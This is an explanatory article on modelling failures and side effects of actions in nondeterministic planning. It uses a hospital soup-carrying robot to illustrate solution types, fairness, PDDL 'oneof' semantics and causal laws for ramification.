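# Specifying failures and side effects of actions in nondeterministic planning models

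## Actions with several possible outcomes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with deciding in advance what an agent should do. A planner is a program that takes a description of the agent's actions (the action model), a starting situation and a goal, and searches for a way of acting that leads from the start to the goal. The planner can only account for effects that the model includes, so if no action in the model can spill anything, no plan will include cleaning up a spill.

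Classical planning assumes that an action taken in a given situation has exactly one result. Real actions often have several possible results. Nau's (2019) lecture slides, *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, give three reasons: actions have unintended outcomes, events outside the agent's control interfere, and some things, such as the roll of a die, are inherently uncertain. A nondeterministic model lists an action's possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

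### Facts, states and transitions

A hospital robot has to bring a tray with a bowl of soup from the kitchen to a ward, and its only action is "carry". A small model of its world needs three facts, which are statements that are true or false at any moment: "the tray is in the ward", "the soup is spilled" and "the ward door is open". If the tray is not in the ward, it is in the kitchen. A state assigns true or false to every fact, so three facts make eight states and *n* facts make 2ⁿ. The number of states grows quickly, so people write models in terms of facts and leave the states implicit. At the start, the tray is in the kitchen, the soup is in its bowl and the door is open.

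An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The precondition of "carry" is that the tray is in the kitchen and the door is open. In a nondeterministic model the effects come as several alternative outcomes, exactly one of which occurs. An outcome mentions only what changes. Everything else follows from a rule called persistence: a fact keeps its value unless the action description changes it. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2023), in *PRP Rebooted*, a paper about a planner for such models, write the rule as an operator ⊕ that combines a state *s* with an outcome *o*. For each fact *v*,

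(*s* ⊕ *o*)(*v*) = *o*(*v*) if *o* gives *v* a value, and *s*(*v*) otherwise.

Persistence saves a great deal of writing, but it also means that any fact an outcome omits is modelled as unchanged. No outcome of "carry" includes an effect on the door, so in this model carrying a tray never knocks the door shut. The planner will rely on the door staying open, even if the modeller never considered it.

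With the outcomes in place, one function summarises the model. The transition function, usually written γ, takes a state and an action and returns the set of states that might come next. In Nau (2025), in *Acting with Nondeterministic Models*, an action *a* is applicable in a state *s* exactly when γ(*s*, *a*) is not empty. A deterministic action leads to a single next state wherever it is applicable. For the robot in its starting state, γ returns four states, because the tray may or may not arrive and the soup may or may not spill:

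| Outcome of "carry" | Tray | Soup | Failure? | Side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | ward | in the bowl | no | no |
| Messy delivery | ward | spilled | no | yes |
| No movement | kitchen | in the bowl | yes | no |
| Spill in the kitchen | kitchen | spilled | yes | yes |

The number of possible next states depends on the current state. If the soup is already on the floor when the robot tries again, a clean and a messy delivery lead to the same state, and so do the two outcomes in which the robot stays put, so the four outcomes yield only two next states. The "no movement" outcome has no effects, so the state stays the same by persistence.

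### Failure, side effect, harm

The last two columns of the table distinguish failures from side effects. An outcome is a failure if the action's intended effect does not come about. The robot carries the tray to get it to the ward, so any outcome that leaves the tray in the kitchen is a failure. A side effect is any change the action causes other than the intended one. All four combinations occur. For example, a messy delivery is a success with a side effect, and an attempt that changes nothing is a failure without one.

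Successes with side effects are common in the planning literature too. Pereira, Fuggitti and De Giacomo (2021), in *Recognizing LTLf/PLTLf Goals in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, use a well-known test problem in which a car drives between numbered locations and any drive may flatten a tyre, but the car arrives either way. A modeller who listed only the ways driving can fail to reach the destination would miss the flat tyre.

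*Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defines side effects for a whole plan instead of a single action. A plan has a side effect if a fact changes from false to true, or from true to false, between the start and end of the plan and the change is not part of the goal. An action can therefore have a side effect that the plan does not. For example, if the robot spills the soup and somebody refills the bowl before the plan ends, the spill is a side effect of the action, but the plan has no side effect on whether the bowl is full.

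The definitions so far do not involve harm. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* notes that its similar definition does not separate negative side effects from others. The definition of failure likewise does not separate harmful failures from harmless ones. A tray that stays in the kitchen matters a good deal to a diabetic patient waiting for lunch and not at all to one who went home that morning, but the model includes neither patient. Calling an outcome a harm requires saying who is worse off and compared with what, and the model's three facts, about a tray, some soup and a door, are not enough to determine that.

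### Why a plan becomes a policy

A plan can be a simple list of actions if each action has only one outcome. A list is not enough when an action has several possible outcomes, because the right next step depends on which of them occurred. In Nau's example, an agent at a harbour unloads an item from a ship and parks it. Parking may put the item in one of two storage areas or, if both are full, leave it in transit, and no single next action suits all three outcomes.

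The agent needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state it may reach. To execute the policy, the agent observes the current state, performs the action assigned to that state, and repeats until it reaches a state for which the policy has no entry. This works only if the agent can see which outcome occurred, so the robot's sensors must be able to tell a full bowl from an empty one. Planning under this assumption is called fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning.

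A policy of this kind chooses actions based only on the current state. Nau illustrates the limit with an instruction to try a door twice and then go to another one. A failed attempt leaves the state unchanged, so the policy prescribes the same attempt again. For the robot to try "carry" three times and then call a porter, the modeller has to include the number of attempts in the state or use something more expressive than a policy.

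Nondeterminism also appears to make planning computationally harder. *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* (D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina, 2018) gives the standard results that classical planning is PSPACE-complete and FOND planning is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger.

### Three kinds of solution

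A policy may have many possible executions, depending on how the outcomes fall. So "this policy solves the problem" can mean several things. The usual vocabulary comes from Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*:

- A weak solution reaches the goal on at least one possible execution.
- A strong solution reaches the goal on every possible execution, and within a bounded number of steps.
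- A strong cyclic solution may loop, but from every state it can lead to, some continuation still reaches the goal.

In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant express the conditions for weak, strong and strong cyclic solutions in temporal logic as EF goal, AF goal and AG EF goal, respectively. E means "on some execution", A "on every execution", F "eventually" and G "always". Every strong solution is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic solution is also weak.

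Which of these solutions exist depends on the robot's goal. Suppose the goal is only that the tray is in the ward, and the policy is to carry the tray whenever it is in the kitchen. This policy is a weak solution because the first attempt may work. It is not a strong solution because the tray may stay in the kitchen on every attempt, and since the robot has no other action, no strong solution exists. The policy is a strong cyclic solution because the tray is in the kitchen in every non-goal state, and the next attempt may deliver it whether or not there is soup in the bowl.

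If the goal also requires that the soup is not spilled, the policy is still a weak solution, because the soup can be delivered without a spill. The policy is no longer strong cyclic, because no action puts the soup back after a spill. The state after a spill is a dead end, a reachable state from which no policy can reach the goal. Staying in the kitchen does not lead to a dead end, because the action can be retried.

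*Strong cyclic planning*, a University of Freiburg lecture by Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), gives two examples of problems that have strong cyclic solutions but no strong ones. In the first, hitting a coconut may leave it intact, in which case one hits it again. In the second, adding a card to a house of cards may bring the house down, which is worse than no progress, but the cards are still there and one can start over. The tray that does not move is like the coconut. The spill is like the collapsed house of cards only if the modeller gives the robot two more actions, one to bring a tray back from the ward and one to refill the bowl in the kitchen. A policy of returning, refilling and carrying again is then strong cyclic for the more demanding goal. The flat tyre is an easier case. In the instance that Pereira and colleagues describe, there is a spare at the place where the car may need it,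 so the policy has two possible executions, one with a tyre change and one without, and both reach the destination.

Nau calls strong and strong cyclic solutions "safe", meaning that execution never gets caught in a dead end. The term can mislead, because the robot's retry policy is safe in this sense for the undemanding goal even if the robot spills the soup on a patient before reaching that goal.

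### Fairness

A strong cyclic solution keeps the goal within reach but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets there, since the definition allows the tray to stay in the kitchen forever. The guarantee comes from an assumption about the world called fairness: if a state occurs infinitely often in an execution and the agent takes the same action there each time, then each possible outcome of the action follows infinitely often. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) uses fairness to describe both strong and strong cyclic solutions. A policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal on every fair execution, and strong exactly when it reaches the goal with all actions treated as adversarial, as if an opponent picked the outcomes.

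D'Ippolito and colleagues prove that every fair execution of a strong cyclic policy reaches the goal. Suppose that a fair execution never does. Because the model has finitely many states, the execution visits some state infinitely often, and the policy has a path from that state to the goal. By fairness, the execution takes the first step of this path infinitely often, so it also visits the next state on the path infinitely often. The same argument applies to each later step, so the execution reaches the goal, which contradicts the assumption.

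The words "in a state" matter in the definition because an action repeated forever can show all its outcomes overall without showing them all in a particular state. In an example from D'Ippolito and colleagues, an agent wants two coins on the table, both showing heads. It flips the first coin, then the second, and if either shows tails it picks both up and starts again. If the rounds alternate between heads-tails and tails-heads forever, each flip produces both heads and tails infinitely often, yet the agent never gets its two heads. The definition excludes this execution as unfair because, in the state where the first coin shows heads, the second always comes up tails.

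The fairness assumption doesn't limit how many times an action can fail before it succeeds, so no finite number of failed attempts can contradict it. It also applies to unwanted outcomes. If the kitchen puts the robot back in its starting state every day, fairness guarantees infinitely many spills as well as infinitely many clean deliveries. The assumption may also be false, for instance if the robot has a broken wheel. This problem becomes pressing when deciding how many failures a plan should survive.

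### What is lost without probabilities

The main alternative is a probabilistic model, typically a Markov decision process, which gives each action in each state a probability distribution over next states. This contains strictly more information than a set of possible next states, but Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, point out that the probabilities may be unavailable, may change over time or may be hard to estimate, as when a robot meets an unexpected obstacle. Probabilities are also unnecessary when the goal is a guarantee that covers every outcome, however rare. Jensen and colleagues add that planners that work with sets of next states can use compact symbolic methods and scale better.

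If every listed outcome has a probability above zero, a policy is strong cyclic exactly when it reaches the goal with probability 1, whatever the actual probabilities are. Aminof and colleagues restate this known result and then show that it fails for goals about the order of events. In one example, an agent moves back and forth along three positions and can go left or right from the middle. An execution in which the agent strictly alternates between left and right is fair, since both moves occur forever, but the agent never chooses left twice in a row. If the two moves had fixed probabilities above zero, the agent would eventually choose left twice in a row with probability 1.

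A nondeterministic model does not record how often each outcome occurs. If each attempt independently leaves the tray in the kitchen with probability *q*, the robot needs 1/(1 − *q*) attempts on average. That is about one attempt when *q* is 0.01 and a hundred when *q* is 0.99, but the nondeterministic model is the same in both cases. Jensen and colleagues consider this a practical defect. They observe that nondeterminism in real domains often comes from infrequent errors in actions that otherwise work, and that normally no action is certain to succeed. Strong and strong cyclic solutions have to handle every combination of errors and may therefore not exist, while a weak solution does not guarantee reaching the goal after an error.

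The loss is at least as serious for side effects. Suppose the robot can choose between a smooth corridor, where it spills one bowl in a thousand, and a ramp, where it spills one in two. Both routes have the same four outcomes, so the model gives a planner no reason to prefer the corridor.

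## Listing failures and side effects and writing them down

Listing several outcomes for an action makes its description longer and planning harder, so the modeller first has to decide which actions need more than one. The possibility of failure is not reason enough, because almost any real action can fail, and almost every action would then be nondeterministic.

### One expected outcome or several

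Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Models*, treat whether to model failures as a design choice. They write that it often makes sense to model only the "nominal" case, in which an action succeeds, even if the action may fail. The agent then monitors what happens and recovers from any failure it detects by planning again or running a recovery routine. For the hospital robot, "carry" would have a single outcome, the clean delivery. If the sensors show the tray still in the kitchen after an attempt, the robot plans again from there, and the new plan is to carry the tray.

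Leaving a failure out of the model and replanning when it happens is reasonable for a tray that doesn't move, since the failure only wastes time. It works poorly for a spill. Suppose the robot could put a lid on the bowl before setting off. In a model with only the clean delivery, soup never spills, so the planner leaves out the lid as a wasted step. Replanning after the spill is too late, because the robot has no action that refills the bowl. An outcome therefore belongs in the model if the agent would want to prepare for it or choose a different action because of it. If the agent can deal with the outcome just as well afterwards, the modeller can leave it to replanning.

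Some actions have no nominal case. In their later textbook, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2024), Ghallab, Nau and Traverso give the example of parking an item at the harbour. Other actors are parking and delivering items from other ships at the same time, so nobody can predict which storage area will have room. At a busy port, it is normal for an item to end up in transit even when nothing has malfunctioned. If the modeller picked any one outcome as the expected one, the agent would probably spend much of its time replanning.

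Safety is another reason to list several outcomes for an action. Ghallab and colleagues argue that in safety-critical applications a very unlikely outcome matters as much as a likely one. Their example is a failure of the energy distribution on an aeroplane, which designers have to plan for even though the nominal case is obvious.

The same book points out that even when outcomes are listed, an agent following a policy can meet execution failures and events that none of them covers, and must then replan to find a new policy. For "carry", the modeller has to keep the spill outcome. Dropping the outcome in which the tray stays put would do little harm, though it would create a false guarantee that one attempt is enough.

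### Going through an action

Sardiña (2025), in the lecture course *AI Classical and Non-deterministic Planning*, gives everyday examples of actions with several possible outcomes. Someone crossing a slippery floor may fall and perhaps get hurt, a gripper may fail to pick up an object and need another try, and a block may drop to the table during stacking. A step along a corridor may or may not bring the walker to the end. Nothing fails in the corridor example, but the model leaves out the corridor's definite length, so it must allow both outcomes.

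People who list outcomes from memory will tend to list the failures they have already seen. It helps to put the same five questions to every action:

| Question | Possible answer for "carry" | New fact needed |
|---|---|---|
| Can everything stay as it was? | The tray stays in the kitchen | none |
| Can only part of the effect come about? | The robot leaves the tray in the corridor | "the tray is in the corridor" |
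| Can the effect fall on the wrong object or place? | The tray goes to another ward | "the tray is in the other ward" |
| Can anything else change? | The soup spills | none |
| Can the agent lose something it needs later? | The battery runs flat | "the battery is charged" |

Filling in the last column takes most of the effort. An outcome can only change facts that the model contains. In the three-fact model, a tray is either in the ward or in the kitchen, so there is no state for a tray abandoned in the corridor. If the modeller records that tray as "still in the kitchen", the policy will send the robot to the kitchen to fetch a tray that isn't there.

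Failures and side effects can also occur together, as when the tray stays in the kitchen and the soup spills. So after answering the five questions separately, the modeller has to decide which combinations can happen.

In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed reports on 445 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that scientists use for deep-sea surveys. They counted any departure from the dive plan as a failure event, and 192 deployments (43%) had at least one. Only 24 deployments (5%) ended in an aborted mission, and the other 421 achieved their main objectives. The crew sometimes handled the recovery, so these figures don't show how Sentry would have done alone. Two language models first sorted the written reports. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications, and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. That disagreement is a reason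 to trust the totals more than the finer categories.

The same study divides the effects of failures into three groups, chosen with task planners in mind. A "deviative" effect means that a behaviour did not lead to the expected next state, as when a current carries the vehicle to a different place. The first three questions in the table should reveal most of these. A "degradative" effect leaves the operation looking normal for now, as when poor line-following drains the battery. These effects are easy to miss because the action succeeds, so the table includes a question about lost resources. An "abortive" effect ends the mission. In a planning model, it would usually appear as a dead end. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the agent's other actions as well as the one that failed.

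Thierauf and Scheutz also sort failures by cause: hardware, software, the environment and human error. None of these accounts for a majority, so a modeller who considers only broken parts will miss many failures. It helps to ask the five questions again for each cause. For example, a modeller who asks what else can change in Sentry's environment may notice that a running thruster can stir up sediment that blocks the view.

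More than one in five of Sentry's faults were constant, and these need different treatment from intermittent ones. A list of outcomes suits an intermittent fault, because each attempt may succeed or fail. A constant fault, such as a broken wheel, persists from one attempt to the next. If the modeller writes it as "the tray may stay in the kitchen", fairness implies that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. A better model includes an outcome that makes a new fact, "the wheel is broken", true, and makes every later attempt depend on that fact.

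A modeler can also list too many outcomes. In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) call a model sound if every transition it allows can really happen, and complete if it allows every transition that can really happen. Forgetting a possible spill makes the model incomplete, while adding an impossible outcome makes it unsound. If the impossible outcome is a dead end, the planner may report that no safe policy exists when there is one.

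### Outcomes from hazard analysis and from experiments

Engineers collect failures using a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Experts go through a system or process, identify the ways it can fail and analyse what would follow. Normally they also have to study the result by hand to find actions that reduce the risk. *Automated Computation of Therapies Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in the Medical Domain* (Luttermann, Baake and colleagues, 2024) automates this last step by turning the FMEA model into a Markov decision process, which an existing solver uses to compute the best therapy for a patient. A Markov decision process needs probabilities, but a modeller without them could presumably still take the failures and effects from an FMEA and write them as plain outcomes.

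Verma and colleagues find the outcomes by experiment. Their program starts with the names of a robot's capabilities and a vocabulary of facts, and works out what each capability requires and does. A precondition or effect can list a fact as true, list it as false, or omit it. The program takes two of these candidates and uses a FOND planner to construct a policy for which they give contradictory predictions. The robot then runs the policy several times, usually in a simulator, and the program discards at least one of the candidates. It estimates how often each outcome occurs only after it has found the possible outcomes.

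Experiments can reveal outcomes that no expert would have thought of, but they can easily miss rare ones. If an outcome occurs in 1% of attempts, the probability that it never appears in a hundred independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the questions in the table are still needed to find unlikely failures, which include many of the ones that matter for safety.

### Writing "carry" in a planning language

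Many planners read action descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Its nondeterministic version adds the word "oneof". Scheck, Niveau and Zanuttini (2021), in *Knowledge Compilation for Nondeterministic Action Languages*, give an idealised version of this language a precise meaning. An effect is built from a few pieces, which they write as symbols:

| In PDDL | Symbol | Meaning |
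|---|---|---|
| `(p)` | +p | *p* becomes true |
| `(not (p))` | −p | *p* becomes false |
| `(and)` | ε | nothing changes |
| `(and A B)` | A ⊓ B | *A* and *B* both happen, at the same time |
| `(when C A)` | C ▷ A | *A* happens if *C* holds; otherwise nothing changes |
| `(oneof A B)` | A ∪ B | exactly one of *A* and *B* happens |

The pieces can go inside one another, and persistence takes care of every fact that the description omits. With the four outcomes from the original model, the tray action looks like this:

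```
(:action carry
  :precondition (and (not (tray-in-ward)) (door-open))
  :effect (and
    (oneof (tray-in-ward) (and))
    (oneof (soup-spilled) (and))))
```

One "oneof" covers whether the tray arrives or stays where it is, and the other covers whether the soup spills. The outer "and" combines each tray result with each soup result, giving all four outcomes.

The modeller could also write a single "oneof" with all four outcomes in it. Nau describes "park" in this flat style, with one precondition and three mutually exclusive lists of effects. Flat lists can become very long, but they make it easy to leave out a combination. Two separate choices inside an "and" amount to the assumption that any result of one can accompany any result of the other. If soup can only spill on the way to the ward and the robot never turns back, the spill in the kitchen is impossible, and the effect should be:

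```
(oneof (and (tray-in-ward)
            (oneof (soup-spilled) (and)))
       (and))
```

A common mistake is to read `oneof` as an ordinary "or". Someone who wants to record that the tray may arrive and the soup may spill might write `(oneof (tray-in-ward) (soup-spilled))`. But `oneof` makes exactly one of the two effects happen, so the model omits two of the four possible outcomes, the one where the tray arrives and the soup spills and the one where neither happens.

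### Failures that depend on the state

The list of possible outcomes can differ from one state to another. At the harbour, "deliver" has three possible outcomes from one storage area and two from the other. To get the same effect for the robot, the modeller can add a fact, "the floor is wet", and put the spill under a condition:

```
:effect (and
  (oneof (tray-in-ward) (and))
  (when (floor-wet)
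    (oneof (soup-spilled) (and))))
```

With a full bowl, "carry" now has two possible next states on a dry floor and four on a wet one. If the robot has an action that dries the floor, a policy that dries it first and then carries the tray as often as necessary is strong cyclic, even for the goal that forbids spilled soup.

The condition is correct only if a dry floor makes a spill impossible. If a dry floor only makes spills less common, the new description wrongly rules them out, and the planner will treat drying the floor as a sure way to prevent them. A nondeterministic model cannot express that an outcome is less common, so the modeller should then keep the spill as a possible outcome in every state.

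The robot also has to be able to detect whether the floor is wet, since a policy can't depend on a fact that the sensors don't detect. Ghallab and colleagues suggest treating an outcome as nondeterministic when it depends on something the agent doesn't know. They compare this with random number generators, many of which are deterministic programs whose output people treat as random. Similarly, a storage area at the harbour is either full or not at any moment, but the model doesn't include this fact, so the outcome of parking is nondeterministic.

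Finding the right condition can be hard even with good records. Thierauf and Scheutz describe a sensor that consistently fails in the middle of a deployment. The cause may be a setting that switches the sensor off after a certain time, but because the failure correlates with depth, a modeller might write "when deep, the sensor fails". A planner using that condition would keep the vehicle in shallow water, where the sensor would still fail.

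A "when" condition tests the state before the action, which surprises people. Suppose that spilled soup wets the floor, and the modeller adds `(when (soup-spilled) (floor-wet))` next to the other effects. The first time the soup spills, the floor stays dry in the model, because the soup was still in the bowl when the action began. The modeller can write `(and (soup-spilled) (floor-wet))` inside the outcome instead. Scheck and colleagues also study a version of the language with a sequence operator, in which a later effect can test the result of an earlier one. Either way, the modeller has to remember that spilled soup wets the floor, and may need to repeat this consequence in every action that can spill something.

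### Adding probabilities

If the frequencies are known, the modeller can use Probabilistic PDDL (PPDDL), which gives each alternative a probability. Verma and colleagues give the example of a café robot. To pick up an item, the robot must have an empty arm and a charged battery, and it must be where the item is. With probability 0.7 it ends up holding the item, with probability 0.2 it loses its charge and nothing else changes, and with probability 0.1 nothing changes. Replacing "probabilistic" with "oneof" and deleting the numbers turns this into a nondeterministic action with the same three outcomes.

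We can use the probabilities to calculate a retry policy's chance of success. The robot's only other actions are putting items down and moving, so it apparently cannot recharge. If it keeps trying until it holds the item or loses its charge, and the attempts are independent, its chance of success *P* satisfies *P* = 0.7 + 0.1*P*, so *P* = 7/9, or about 78%. The nondeterministic version shows only that the policy is a weak solution and not a strong cyclic one.

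It would be a mistake to treat the outcomes as equally likely. Ghallab and colleagues stress that a nondeterministic model is not a probabilistic model with a uniform distribution, because the modeller doesn't know that the distribution is uniform. If each outcome were given a probability of one third, the café robot's calculated chance of success would be 50%.

PPDDL also solves the problem of the floor that is dry but not perfectly safe. Suppose the robot spills one bowl in two on a wet floor and one in a thousand on a dry one. The part of the effect that concerns the soup is then:

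```
(when (floor-wet)
  (probabilistic 0.5 (soup-spilled) 0.5 (and)))
(when (not (floor-wet))
  (probabilistic 0.001 (soup-spilled) 0.999 (and)))
```

A planner that maximises the chance of a clean delivery can now raise that chance by drying the floor, though a spill is still possible on a dry floor.

### No effect, no next state, not applicable

In the model, an attempt that changes nothing has one next state, identical to the current state, while an attempt that the agent cannot make has no next state. The two are easy to confuse because the tray is unchanged in both cases.

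Scheck and colleagues illustrate this with a hunter who shoots at a rabbit. Their model has three facts: the rabbit is alive, the rabbit is in sight, and the rifle is loaded. In PDDL their action would look like this:

```
(:action shoot-rabbit
  :precondition (alive)
  :effect (when (and (in-sight) (loaded))
    (and (not (loaded))
         (oneof (not (in-sight)) (not (alive))))))
```

If the hunter can see the rabbit and the rifle is loaded, he fires. He either kills the rabbit or misses, and then the rabbit hears the shot and runs away. The rifle is empty in both cases, so that effect stands outside the "oneof". The eight states fall into three groups:

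| State before the action | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Rabbit dead (4 states) | none, so the action is not applicable |
| Rabbit alive, but out of sight or rifle empty (3 states) | the same state |
| Rabbit alive and in sight, rifle loaded (1 state) | rabbit alive and out of sight, or dead and in sight; rifle empty in both |

The precondition in this example reflects good sense more than physics. Scheck and colleagues make the action inapplicable to a dead rabbit because there is no point in shooting at one, but a hunter could still do it and waste a bullet. Their model omits this possibility. The omission hardly matters for a rabbit, but a similar one can matter for the hospital robot. A modeller who disapproves of wet floors might add "the floor is dry" to the precondition of "carry". If the floor is wet and the robot can't dry it, the planner will report that no plan exists, even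 though there is a risky one that somebody might want to consider.

A worse mistake is to represent failure as an effect with no next state. Scheck and colleagues write such an effect as ⊥ and mention that it can be interpreted as an execution that fails. That interpretation is dangerous inside a `oneof`. The outcomes of `(oneof A B)` are those of *A* together with those of *B*, and ⊥ has none, so a choice between "the tray arrives" and ⊥ has exactly one outcome, in which the tray arrives. A modeller who meant to add a failure has instead produced an action that always succeeds, and the planner will offer a single "carry" as a strong solution. Writing `(and)` in place of ⊥ gives the intended failure.

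The opposite error is to allow an attempt that cannot succeed. If the modeller forgets the precondition about the door, "carry" still has both possible results for the tray when the door is shut. The planner will then accept a policy in which the robot repeatedly drives at the closed door, because the fairness assumption implies that the tray eventually gets through.

An empty set of next states can also mislead someone checking a model. Suppose they check whether the soup is still in the bowl in every state that can follow "carry". If "carry" is not applicable, the check passes because there are no next states to serve as counterexamples. A check that "carry" always spills the soup passes for the same reason. It is therefore sensible to test that an action is applicable before testing what it guarantees.

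"No effect" means that nothing changes only where persistence holds, so that facts keep their values unless an action changes them. Scheck and colleagues also examine action theories, logical formulas that planners often use internally. In an action theory, a fact that the formula omits can take any value afterwards. A formula that places no restriction on the next state therefore describes an action that may change everything, and a formula for "carry" that never mentions the door allows it to be open or shut afterwards, regardless of its state before. When a model has far more next states than expected, a missing persistence condition is a likely cause.

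### Simultaneous effects that clash

An "and" can combine effects that contradict each other, such as making the same fact true and false. Scheck and colleagues use an example with three facts, *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃:

(+p₁ ∪ (−p₂ ⊓ +p₃)) ⊓ (−p₂ ∪ +p₂)

There are two alternatives on each side, hence four combinations. If all three facts are false beforehand, the results are as follows:

| Left side | Right side | True afterwards, in nondeterministic PDDL | True afterwards, if additions win |
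|---|---|---|---|
| +p₁ | −p₂ | p₁ | p₁ |
| +p₁ | +p₂ | p₁, p₂ | p₁, p₂ |
| −p₂ and +p₃ | −p₂ | p₃ | p₃ |
| −p₂ and +p₃ | +p₂ | no such outcome | p₂, p₃ |

The last combination makes *p*₂ both false and true. Scheck and colleagues define nondeterministic PDDL so that only consistent combinations count, which excludes this one and leaves three outcomes. In STRIPS, an older planning language that describes an action by the facts it adds and deletes, an addition overrides a deletion. Under this rule, the fourth outcome would remain, with *p*₂ true.

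The difference can remove a failure from a model without any warning. Suppose the hospital fits the robot with a pad that dries the floor as it drives, while a spill still leaves the floor wet. A modeller might write:

```
(and (not (floor-wet))
     (oneof (and)
            (and (soup-spilled) (floor-wet))))
```

If the soup spills, the pad makes the floor dry and the soup makes it wet. Nondeterministic PDDL discards this contradictory combination, so the robot in the model never spills anything. If additions override deletions instead, the action has two outcomes, and the floor is wet after a spill. The same action description therefore rules out spills under only the first convention.

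If every combination contains a contradiction, no outcome is left and the action is not applicable. This can be hard to notice in a long description. Scheck and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action written this way is applicable in a given state is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method is known. They start from a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied. The formula is made of clauses such as "*p*₁ or not *p*₂ or not *p*₃", all of which have to be true together. They turn each clause into a "oneof", with +p for *p* and −p for "not *p*", and join them all with "and". A combination of choices is free of contradictions exactly when some assignment of true and false makes every chosen entry correct, so the action is applicable exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

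For an action as small as "carry", the modeller can simply write out the combinations and compare them with the answers to the five questions. The safest cure for a clash is to put the competing changes into separate alternatives:

```
(oneof (not (floor-wet))
       (and (soup-spilled) (floor-wet)))
```

The floor ends up dry if the soup stays in the bowl and wet if it spills. No combination sets the same fact twice, so both conventions give the same two outcomes.

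## Side effects that follow from laws of the domain

A modeller can state side effects once, as laws of the domain, instead of repeating them in every action that can cause them, such as listing a wet floor under each action that can spill soup. Each action then describes only what the robot does directly, such as tipping the tray. Two laws supply the rest: a tipped tray spills whatever is on it, and a spill wets the floor.

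Chains of side effects can be long. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) imagines someone toggling a switch, which turns off the light. A person in the dark room then runs into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Few people would think to include the fire alarm when describing the effects of toggling the switch.

Thielscher also compares the number of statements a model needs with and without laws. Suppose one switch belongs to *n* circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. Covering every combination of switch positions separately takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ action descriptions, whereas the alternative takes 4*n* laws. For ten circuits, that is 2,048 descriptions compared with 40 laws. Much of this difference disappears in a language with conditional effects, since "when" can handle each circuit separately. Laws are still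 easier to maintain, because a modeller can add one without changing the existing action descriptions.

### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

These are the names of three classic difficulties in describing actions. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) surveys them together.

The frame problem is how to avoid listing everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the door when the robot carries a tray. Persistence solves this problem for the robot. Raymond Reiter's solution in logic uses one axiom per fact, stating exactly when that fact is true after an action. The tray is in the ward after an action if the action brought it there, or if it was already there and the action didn't remove it. The number of axioms grows with the number of facts rather than with the number of facts times the number of actions.

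The ramification problem is how to avoid listing everything an action changes indirectly. For "carry", the indirect changes are the spill and wet floor that follow when the tray tips.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to have its normal effect. "Carry" needs an open door, a charged battery, working wheels and a corridor with no bed across it. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues attribute this problem to modelling in general more than to any particular language, because every model leaves out part of the world. A nondeterministic model partly avoids the problem, because the modeller can allow for the tray staying in the kitchen without listing the reasons.

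The solutions to the first two problems interfere with each other. Under persistence, the floor stays dry unless something changes it, and the description of "carry" no longer mentions the floor. A law must therefore override persistence for the floor without affecting anything else.

### Why a plain constraint is not enough

The obvious way to write a law is as a constraint, a formula that must be true in every state, such as "if the soup is spilled, the floor is wet". The next state must then include the action's direct effect, satisfy the constraint and otherwise differ as little as possible from the current state. When the soup spills, this correctly makes the floor wet.

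When the robot mops the floor, the direct effect is a dry floor, but the soup is still spilled, which violates the constraint. The floor has to stay dry because that is the action's direct effect, so only the soup's location can change. In this model, mopping the floor therefore puts the soup back in the bowl, and a planner searching for a way to undo a spill would immediately find this action.

The trouble arises because "if A then B" is logically equivalent to "if not B then not A". *Causal Theories of Action and Change* (McCain and Turner, 1997) points out that a constraint excludes certain states but contains no information about causes. It can't determine which of two facts should change.

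### Laws with a direction

In *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, McCain and Turner replace constraints with causal laws, which work in only one direction. One of their examples has two switches and a light that is on exactly when the switches are both up or both down. Initially, the first switch is down, the second is up and the light is off. Then someone flips the first switch up.

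A plain constraint allows two next states. Either the light comes on, or it stays off and the second switch moves down by itself. Each state involves one change besides the flipped switch, so a preference for small changes doesn't rule out either.

The causal version has two laws: if the switches match, this causes the light to be on, and if they differ, this causes it to be off. To test a candidate for the next state, take the facts that have the same value as before, add the direct effect of the action, and apply the laws. The candidate passes if the result is exactly the candidate, with no fact missing and no contradiction. In symbols, *S*′ is a possible next state when

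*S*′ = { *L* : (*S* ∩ *S*′) ∪ *E* ⊢_C *L* },

where *S* is the old state, *E* the direct effect and *C* the set of laws, and *L* stands for any fact or its negation. The first switch must be up, which leaves four candidates:

| Second switch | Light | Unchanged facts | Added by the laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | on | second switch up | light on | passes |
| down | off | light off | nothing | fails: nothing moves the second switch |
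| up | off | second switch up, light off | light on | fails: the light is both on and off |
| down | on | none | nothing | fails: nothing accounts for the switch or the light |

The second candidate is acceptable under the plain constraint because we can use that constraint to reason backwards from "the first switch is up and the light is off" to "the second switch is down".

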